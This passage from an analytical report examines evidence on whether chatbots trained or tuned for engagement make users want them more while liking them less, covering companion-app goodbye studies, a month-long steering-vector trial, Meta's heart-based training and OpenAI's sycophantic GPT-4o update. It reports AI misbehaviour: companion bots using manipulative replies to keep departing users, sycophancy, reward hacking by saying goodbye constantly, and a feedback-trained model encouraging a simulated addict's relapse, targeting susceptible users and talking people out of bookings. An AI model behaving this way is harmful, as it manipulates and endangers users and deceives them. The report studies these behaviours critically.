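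Romance may have kept these users talking. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. But people may also turn to romance when they already plan to talk for a long time. The calculation can't distinguish these explanations, because it compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation. Halfway through, for example, a message with twice as many messages still to come is simply in a conversation twice as long. The result therefore shows only that romantic messages occur in longer conversations, and Moore and colleagues state that their findings are correlations.

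A reward model like Chai's would learn this pattern even if romance did not prolong conversations. With K set to 2, the last two replies in each conversation get a 0. That is 10% of the replies in a 20-reply conversation, but only 5% in a 40-reply one. If romantic replies occur mostly in the longer conversations, they will get a 0 about half as often as other replies. The reward model will then score them higher, and users will see more of them.

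These 19 people aren't representative of chatbot users, and most of what they wrote can't be sorted into wanting and liking. Many seem to have enjoyed the conversations intensely. One, after realising the chatbot had misled them, wrote to it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight." Users who enjoyed the conversations but later rejected what had happened were more like the smoker who enjoys every cigarette than the addict who gets little pleasure from his drug. If asked during the conversations whether they liked them, they might have answered very favourably.

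### Replies to a goodbye

A user's goodbye makes it easier to distinguish staying from wanting to stay, because she has just said that she means to leave. The marketing researcher Julian De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that his team studied goodbyes for this reason. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the team first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent included a goodbye, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations.

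The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59 per cent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The average for these five was 37 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never replied manipulatively. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to need the user, and describing physical restraint.

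In an experiment to test whether such replies work, 1,161 American adults talked for fifteen minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. They then had to choose a farewell from a short list and send it. Jessie answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages from both experiments were:

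| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

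All five replies kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The hint worked best by far. People recognised it as manipulative, but it was one of two replies that didn't significantly increase their intention to stop using the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users eventually abandon a platform that makes them worse off, but a company that uses hints may never get the warning of seeing users leave.

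### Did enjoyment explain the extra messages?

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how interested they had been in continuing for fun. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a reply's effect on behaviour went through each feeling. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra time, messages or words. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words, but not the extra time, presumably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left.

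A further experiment with 1,160 people compared only the hint and the ordinary goodbye. Among those who had chatted for fifteen minutes, expected enjoyment was about the same after the hint (56.8 out of 100) as after the ordinary goodbye (57.7), but curiosity was higher after the hint (67.7 versus 52.5). People who had chatted for only five minutes showed much the same pattern, and the hint kept them just as long, so its effect didn't depend on a relationship built up over time.

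This is good evidence that a chatbot can prolong a conversation without making it seem more enjoyable. It's weaker evidence about liking as the conversation went on, because participants were asked whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun, not whether the extra minute and a half was pleasant. Kahneman and colleagues would call this predicted utility. Curiosity and expected enjoyment were also closely correlated (0.74), so people who wanted to hear the secret mostly expected to enjoy it too.

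The result also does not show incentive salience. "I want to say one more thing" is an incomplete message, so people naturally ask what the thing is, as they would if a departing friend said it. But the ordinary goodbye wished participants a calm and peaceful day, which gave them nothing to reply to. To separate manipulation from ordinary turn-taking, the researchers would have needed another comparison, in which Jessie said goodbye and asked an innocent question.

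Some participants also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, fifty for each tactic, and judged that 43 per cent of participants had replied politely. One participant whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. In three-quarters of these conversations, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

The repeated goodbyes are the best evidence here about endorsement. People who say twice that they are leaving have a considered desire to leave, yet their messages still lengthen the conversation. If K were 1, even a reply that provoked "You can't stop me" would get a 1. But people can answer out of courtesy or annoyance without feeling any craving, so the signal can go against what a person wants without rewarding a craving.

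The experiment also required participants to say goodbye after a session they were paid to complete, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone with a train to catch. It covered only one conversation, and to learn whether people come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, researchers have to follow them for longer, as a month-long trial has since done.

### What developers say about engagement

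In 2023 Chai openly treated engagement as the goal, and Irvine and colleagues wrote that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. When De Freitas and his colleagues tested companion apps, Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie showed advertisements and every app except Flourish sold premium features, so the companies had reason to value time spent and return visits. Some companion companies have since restricted who can use their products. Moore and colleagues note, for example, that Character.AI has announced an end to open-ended roleplay for users under 18. That change protects some users, but it doesn't determine what the company optimises in its chatbots for adults.

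Developers of general assistants describe their aims differently. OpenAI says, in explaining the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves room for longer use that helps people, and someone at OpenAI has to decide which use does. Anthropic similarly says in its constitution for Claude that people should return because Claude is of real value to them, as they would to a friend who cares about them, and not from compulsion.

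These are statements of policy, and a company may measure something different. OpenAI has said that it tracks return visits. A company can use such a measure to shape a model without turning it into a training label. If it tests ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one that brings the most people back, it has selected the model's behaviour based on return visits. Chai did something like this when it ran its thirty-day test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best at lengthening conversations.

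The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. If the report is right, OpenAI's practice departed from its published aims. But it is unclear from the summary whether "optimised" means training on engagement signals or choosing between finished versions by how much people used them.

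### The Microsoft memo

In June 2026, a leaked planning document made this gap between public and internal aims unusually clear. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reported that the plan for Scout, an assistant that can send emails and edit calendars on a person's behalf, had three phases, the first of which was "Make people addicted." This phase involved building tools that would make people depend on the product daily, which was already happening, according to the document. Futurism's *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted"* reported that Scout had over 1,000 users inside Microsoft, also according to the document. One employee called the language "very troubling", while another asked whether addiction wasn't the aim of all major technology companies' software.

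Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected the idea in a message to about 50 top engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent*. He called addiction "absolutely a non goal" and wrote that he didn't know what the document was or who had written it. But 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* reported that the document named its authors as Omar Shahine, the vice-president in charge of Scout, and Jakob Werner, another executive. It also included a note that they had written it with AI and that a human had verified every sentence.

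A Microsoft spokesman said the company wanted to give people time back, not increase their screen time. Android Authority (2026) found this hard to reconcile with the memo. Both could be true, because an assistant that answers someone's email could reduce her screen time and still be something she can't do without. Dwell time would not measure this daily dependence, which might show up as frequent, very short visits, or as tasks the assistant completes while she is away from the screen.

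It's also unclear what "addicted" means here. The technology industry often uses the word for a product that customers like and use a lot, and someone can depend on a calendar every day without craving it. Battelle (2026), in *Should AI Be Addictive?*, traces the industry's interest in addiction to advertising, which rewards companies for holding people's attention. He points out that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and that OpenAI is now building one. By that reasoning, OpenAI's promise about time-on-site will cost it more to keep.

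The memo is evidence of what two executives wanted from a product. The published passages don't mention training a model on clicks, return visits or anything else users do, and Nadella's denial doesn't address training either.

### Can a chatbot's behaviour reveal how it was trained?

Little has been published about how these chatbots are trained, and their behavior doesn't reliably show what developers rewarded. A chatbot may plead with users to stay because it learned from human writing, in which characters often beg each other not to leave. Chai deliberately trained GPT-J on fiction. Many companion apps also let users write the characters, and a user may ask for a possessive one.

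The comparison between apps gives the inference little support. Chai, the one company known to have used continued conversation as a training label, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. Chai may have changed its methods between 2023 and the test, and the rates could also depend on which characters the researchers happened to meet. Four-fifths of the messages that Moore and colleagues studied came from conversations with GPT-4o, but the romance in them doesn't show whether OpenAI trained that model on conversation length, users' approval or neither.

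A better test would be to train two copies of the same chatbot on the same conversations, one with Chai's continuation label and one with the label for accepted replies, and then compare how they respond when a user says goodbye. If the copy trained on the continuation label tried to keep users from leaving more often, the label would be the likely cause. Chai released its data and models, so independent researchers could run a version of this test without any company's cooperation.

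## A trial that measured liking and wanting for AI over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking separate in British adults who talked to an AI regularly for a month. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, cites Robinson and Berridge for the idea that the two can separate. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

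### Making one model friendlier or colder

The researchers needed versions of one chatbot that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the user's life. A relationship-avoiding version is formal and impersonal.

They made these versions with a steering vector. A language model represents text as a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's list at one stage. Suppose the model's list had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1), and the steering vector was (1, −2, 0). Adding the vector gives (3, 3, 1), adding half of it gives (2.5, 4, 1), and subtracting it gives (1, 7, 1). The vector's multiplier, λ (lambda), is 1, 0.5 and −1 in these cases.

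To find a vector that controls friendliness, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model much smaller than the leading systems, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and remained coherent.

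Written instructions would have been simpler, but a participant can persuade a chatbot to depart from them. When simulated users asked for less friendliness, models with written instructions became about 4 points less friendly on a 10-point scale. Similar requests changed the steered model's friendliness by less than 0.25 points, though that test used stronger steering than the trial did.

Besides making the model friendlier, the vector made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. In automated tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. Participants with a friendlier model therefore probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial's results don't show which of the two they responded to.

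### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial had 2,026 participants, chosen to resemble the British adult population. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five values of λ, a subject to discuss (either emotional and personal matters or British political issues), and a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to the results.

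In a second trial, 1,506 people talked once to one of the same chatbots and answered questions again a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are less reliable than comparisons within either trial.

To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and how likeable the chatbot was, each from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, they asked once a week how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, a feeling they call separation distress. At the start and end of the month, participants also said how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future.

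### The friendlier models lost most of their lead

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two groups at any stage, so people seem to have tired of the friendliness rather than found the models less useful.

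Slightly more than half of the drop in the friendlier models' lead came from people warming to the colder models. Engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Over the nineteen sessions after the first, that is a real but small fall of about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a rise of nearly 4.

"Engaging" is also an awkward word for liking. Irvine and colleagues used it at Chai for whatever keeps users writing, and someone could call a chatbot engaging because it is hard to leave. Mood is a better check, because Kirk and colleagues asked how pleasant people felt immediately before and after each conversation. On average, the relationship-seeking models improved mood by about 3 points more than the others. Their mood improvements shrank by 0.12 points per session, while those from the relationship-avoiding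 models showed no significant decline. This supports the claim that conversations with the relationship-seeking models became less pleasant, though again only slightly.

### Sadness and plans for more

Participants were 6 points sadder to finish conversations with the relationship-seeking models than with the relationship-avoiding ones. This sadness rose in every group over the month, by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose faster with friendlier models, by an estimated rate of about 2.5 points a week at λ = 1 compared with 1.3 at λ = −1. Most of the rise therefore didn't depend on how friendly the model was.

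At the end of the month, participants who had used the relationship-seeking models also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship, after adjustment for their initial answers. Those who had discussed emotional matters scored 7.4 points higher than those who had discussed politics. Among people who had only one conversation, neither the model nor the topic made a significant difference a month later. Because the trial assigned models and topics at random, these results are some of its best evidence that repeated use changes what people go on to seek.

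Kirk and colleagues consider the innocent explanation that attachment rose and enjoyment fell as they do in a long friendship or marriage, where the early excitement fades while attachment deepens. They reply that healthy attachment also brings a growing sense of connection, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, especially with the friendlier models. This makes the comparison less convincing, but it doesn't show that the attachment was a craving. People can be sad to leave a workplace without craving it, even if they felt better understood there in the first year than in the tenth.

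### Is sadness at parting a kind of wanting?

Wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, comes before the reward, so a trial could measure it by asking participants how strongly they felt like opening the chat when they saw its icon, or by counting how often they opened it unprompted. Kirk and colleagues' question is instead about a feeling when the conversation is over. Someone can be sad that a holiday has ended without having felt any urge to go on it, and may be sad because they enjoyed it.

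The timing of the rise makes this problem worse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the rise was driven by the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Suppose a participant rates her sadness 40 in each of the first three weeks, then 48 in the last because the study is ending. A straight line fitted to her four answers rises by 2.4 points a week, although her rating changed only in the last week. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes a framework for studying difficulty in adapting when an AI relationship changes. It leaves open whether such difficulty adds anything to "an understandable response to loss", and the same doubt applies to the rise in this trial.

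Intentions to seek AI companionship avoid the problem of the last week's sadness, but they are what this report calls considered desires. A person may sensibly plan to talk to AI more because a month's experience has taught her that it is pleasant enough and always available, without any cue-triggered pull.

One measure in the trial, reliance, comes closer to wanting, though Kirk and colleagues make less of it. It combines acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People assigned to emotional conversations scored 7 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics in the first week, and 10 points higher by the fourth. Their conversations began 2.7 points ahead on engagingness but lost 0.22 points per session relative to political ones, which would leave them about 1.5 points behind by the end. Relative to the politics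 group, then, the measure closer to wanting rose gradually while the measure of liking fell. But people who spend a month discussing their problems with a chatbot will think of it when they have a problem, and the reliance score doesn't separate that from the urge to talk.

### Saying goodbye

People can misreport their feelings, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye did so on their own time.

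After the month, 44 per cent of participants said goodbye, compared with 28 per cent of those who had talked to a chatbot only once. Those who said goodbye after the month had much higher separation distress than those who didn't (66 against 36), which suggests that the reported sadness had some connection to behaviour. However, participants with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest at λ = 0.5, but it was also high for the coldest model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a formal system would respond to a goodbye. This fits their finding that 16 per cent of people felt worse about the coldest model after saying goodbye to it, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the others. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, but if curiosity can make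 people stay to say goodbye, then staying doesn't measure attachment alone.

This was the only point at which participants chose whether to talk to the chatbot. Otherwise the researchers decided when participants talked to it and for roughly how long, and paid them to do it. Everyone had a similar amount of exposure, so the models could be compared fairly. But nobody could show growing wanting by opening the app more often, or lose interest and stop coming without leaving the study. Kirk and colleagues concede that they don't know whether the colder models, which their participants grew to like, would keep real users.

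Observing people's free use of AI wouldn't have been enough either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a chatbot for similar amounts of time may do so for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance, or because they depend on it to manage their emotions.

### Counting the people whose wanting rose as their liking fell

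Averages can rise and fall without any one person showing both changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted one line to each participant's ratings of liking and another to her separation distress, and sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Separation distress fell | 12.7% | 19.1% |

They describe the 23.4 per cent whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing "signals of dependency formation". One additional person showed this pattern for every 20 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, which implies rates of roughly 26 and 21 per cent respectively. The difference was one additional person in every 12 when emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model were compared with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding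 one.

The table shows that distress rose for 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell for 42.5 per cent. If the two had changed independently, 29 per cent of participants (0.682 × 0.425) would have shown both changes. Only 23.4 per cent did, because liking and distress tended to move in the same direction, as Rolls would expect. (Some people may also have given higher answers to everything as the weeks passed.) A separate brain process for wanting isn't needed to explain the 23.4 per cent.

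Random variation in the answers will also put some people in the dependency group. Suppose a man likes the chatbot equally throughout, but his ratings wander between 55 and 65. The line through them is about equally likely to tilt slightly up or slightly down. If his sadness rises in the last week because the study is ending, this method has about an even chance of putting him in that group. It uses only the direction of each line, so he counts as much as someone whose enjoyment collapsed.

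Kirk and colleagues partly answer this objection by also comparing the size of the changes. They subtracted each person's trend in liking from that person's trend in distress, and the gap was larger on average in the groups with relationship-seeking models or emotional conversations, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. Random variation should be about the same in every group, so it can't readily explain this difference or the extra case in every 20 people. But both results follow largely from the averages already described. If the friendlier models make liking drift down and the colder ones make it drift up, liking will fall for more of the people with friendlier models. The sorting shows that some individuals had both changes, but it adds little evidence about what caused them.

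### Liking and attachment peaked together

More friendliness didn't always have a stronger effect. The model with λ = 0.5 was the most engaging and led to the most attachment and the strongest intentions to seek AI companionship, while people reacted less favourably to λ = 1. This differs from drug addiction, where a larger dose usually produces more dependence. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have some defence against a chatbot that is too obviously trying to befriend them.

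This also matters for what a company would get by maximising engagement, though none of these models had been trained on clicks, conversation length or any other engagement signal. A developer who adjusted λ to maximise users' attachment would have chosen about the same value as one who maximised the chatbot's likeability. Averaged over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 7 points more likeable and were 6 points sadder to leave them. Liking and wanting separated only over time, and at the end of the month the models that people were sadder to leave were still the ones they found more engaging.

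Commercial models have been moving towards that peak. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.27, so their trial covered the range of friendliness found in ordinary products. The trend doesn't show why models became friendlier, but the researchers suspect training on users' first impressions, which is a different signal from continued conversation.

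### No improvement in wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after a month of chatbot use. Relationship-seeking models made no discernible difference to emotional or social health, so the trial didn't show a benefit, such as reduced loneliness, that would make people's wish for more use look reasonable. For emotional health, the estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes an effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

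People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics improved by 0.16, while those who discussed their feelings stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues call this a missed opportunity, though the comparison with single-conversation participants is between the two trials and so wasn't randomised. They also call their count of extra dependency cases the "number needed to harm", a standard medical term that is misleading here because the harm is a pattern in people's ratings.

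The trial also didn't measure whether participants minded being drawn to the chatbot, so it provides no evidence on whether people disown this kind of wanting.

Lonelier participants responded in a way that looks like wanting without liking. People with worse social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging, by 2.9 points per standard deviation, but ended with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by 3.2 points. A simpler explanation for that intention is that a person with few people to talk to may expect to need a chatbot even if she doesn't think much of it.

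### How far this supports the first premise

The first premise is that wanting can grow while liking does not. The trial moderately supports a weaker version of this premise outside drugs and gambling. With repeated use, people can grow more attached to a friendly chatbot and more inclined to seek AI company, while their enjoyment of it falls slightly. The fall can be small because the premise only requires the gap between wanting and liking to widen. A more serious limitation is that the trial used sadness and intentions as measures of wanting, and these are poor substitutes for cue-triggered wanting. The trial also offers no evidence of incentive sensitisation, which a month of ratings couldn't have detected.

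Very few studies of chatbot dependence are experiments of this kind. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 36 studies of AI dependence, of which 19 were correlational and ten were interviews or analyses of online forums. The correlational studies typically used questionnaires modelled on those for other technology addictions, which the review describes as insufficiently validated. In one survey, over 76 per cent of regular users showed mild to moderate problematic use. A share that large may mean that the questionnaire counts much ordinary use as problematic. The review also describes an experiment in which the intervention had no significant effect, but people who used chatbots on their own initiative had a higher risk of problematic use. This is a reason for caution about a trial that assigned everyone to talk to an AI.

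### Attachment or addiction?

Some researchers are more willing to use the word addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that chatbots resemble established behavioural addictions because they are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little social risk. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on research led by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia. The research suggests that chatbots are fuelling addiction by granting almost any request so easily, and that their design may be partly to blame. Shen and her colleagues studied what users wrote on Reddit, so, as with the teenagers' posts about Character.AI, they can't tell how common the problem is.

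A good reference librarian who answers the phone has the same features the first argument lists, so those features can't be enough for addiction. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction, including Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues in 2025, say there is too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or can't function normally. The trial's results are closer to the critics' view, since a month of daily use did no measurable harm on average. But the trial studied the general population, and Kirk and colleagues note that reports of mental health crises suggest that vulnerable people could be seriously harmed.

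Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defines generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems together with difficulty in stopping, and other work that treats feeling "incompleteness" without access to AI as a sign of an emotional bond. Under definitions like these, sadness at parting counts towards addiction almost automatically. By Berridge and Robinson's account it shouldn't, because a person can be attached to someone without wanting their company more than they enjoy it, and can crave a cigarette without being attached to it.

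Another trial of similar length reflects more of people's own behaviour. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes how researchers assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* summarises what appears to be the same trial, which combined logs of use with people's own reports. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was linked to more emotional reliance and loneliness in some cases, while other people got short-term relief or companionship. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

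## Whether ratings and reflective judgements do better

The platform can't tell from usage logs why the student was still scrolling at midnight, but it could ask her. A heart or a star rating under a clip comes closest to recording liking. If the platform asks her at breakfast whether the evening was well spent, her answer is evidence of endorsement. If she opens the app again the next weekend without a notification, her return may reflect a considered desire.

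Developers can train on any of these signals much as they do on clicks, but the signals differ in how many people supply them and in what a system learns to do when it maximises them.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply by holding a finger on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on these reactions. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies got a heart, so the researchers put together a million examples in which 10 per cent had one, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Replies without one were labelled 0, whether the user disliked the reply or just never uses hearts.

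Chai's reward model only chose among a chatbot's drafts, but Meta used its reward model to change the chatbot itself. The training already rewarded helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), as predicted by models trained on annotators' judgements. The researchers added predicted hearts with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, then tested the three chatbots on real users, with at least a million messages for each:

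| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 per cent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they achieved this "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the same chatbot's helpfulness fell by 16 per cent.

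People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every reply. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't.

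This is the opposite of the bias in Chai's label, which favoured replies that kept people writing. Training on approval therefore doesn't have to prolong use. But hearts have other biases. The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Users may also heart a companion's message more out of affection for the companion than enjoyment of the message.

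Meta chose hearts partly because they predict whether people come back. When the share of a new user's replies that got a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For someone with a 20 per cent chance of still being active, that would mean a chance of about 21 per cent. The link is weak and may not be causal, but Meta's decision shows how a company can choose a measure of liking because it predicts retention.

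### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

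Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when tests on users look good.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The month-long trial of friendlier and colder chatbots later gave this diagnosis some support, since Kirk and colleagues concluded from it that early ratings overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking models in the long run.

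People can enjoy flattery without craving it. Someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may simply enjoy the praise, and the harm comes from believing it. Approval signals reward whatever pleases people when they give the rating, so they can mislead a developer even when wanting and liking match.

### Singling out susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with problems such as gambling, smoking, drinking and drug use. A second language model took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers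 counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, then repeated the process.

When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage their harmful habits. When only 2 per cent of users did, it still learned to encourage those users' harmful habits but gave the others appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users because the notes it received described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

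A made-up example shows why training favours a model that encourages only susceptible users. Suppose good advice gets an 8 from most users but a 3 from the susceptible 2 per cent, who would give encouragement a 9. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 7.90, while one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. Training moves towards the second model because it scores higher, but the averages are so close that a company monitoring them might not notice the difference.

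The notes don't have to mention gullibility. In another version of the experiment, susceptible users were associated with the colour red and the others with blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In a further version, half the users were susceptible but their opening messages were no different, so the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

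One of the invented users, Pedro, has a methamphetamine addiction and has lost custody of his children. He has been clean for three days, can barely stay awake at work, and asks whether he should take a small hit to get through the week. The researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying. The model wrote that it needed to validate Pedro's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy, and that it would tell him a small hit was exactly what he needed.

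Pedro is trying to stay clean and talks of quitting again after payday, so his craving is one he disowns. If he gave the reply a thumbs-up, training would treat the encouragement as a success. Ratings can therefore favour disowned cravings too, because people can approve of replies that feed those cravings.

Pedro's case reveals less about the model's motives than it seems to. The researchers' instructions pushed the model to keep examining why it had each goal, and the researchers acknowledge that such written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

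Williams and colleagues also decided in advance that some of their simulated users would reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and some people probably would reward replies that gave them permission to gamble or drink. But real feedback is much scarcer than in the simulation, which produced a rating for every reply. Meta's users put a heart on about one reply in a thousand, and so little data may make it much harder to find a small group of susceptible people.

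Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Even when three-quarters of the training data came from standard safety datasets, the model encouraged harmful habits, though it did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a task where the booking tool always failed, the model stopped falsely claiming that it had booked the ticket and learned to talk users out of booking.

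Meta's later experiment with real users doesn't settle whether models target a small share of users in practice. Han and colleagues reported no such targeting, but they compared averages and types of conversation, which could easily hide bad behaviour towards 2 per cent of users. OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within days, but that model seems to have flattered users in general rather than a small group.

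### Recommending what people would ideally choose

A person rating a reply or a clip isn't asked whether she wants to be drawn to it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a more direct way to use endorsement. They built recommendation systems that made suggestions in real time from either a person's actual preferences or her ideal ones. In a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people, the recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more.

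This is good evidence that clicks and endorsement can favour different content, since a system that maximised clicks would have chosen the recommendations people thought less worthwhile. It doesn't show that their actual preferences were cravings, because someone who would ideally watch a documentary after work might choose a comedy without feeling a strong pull towards it.

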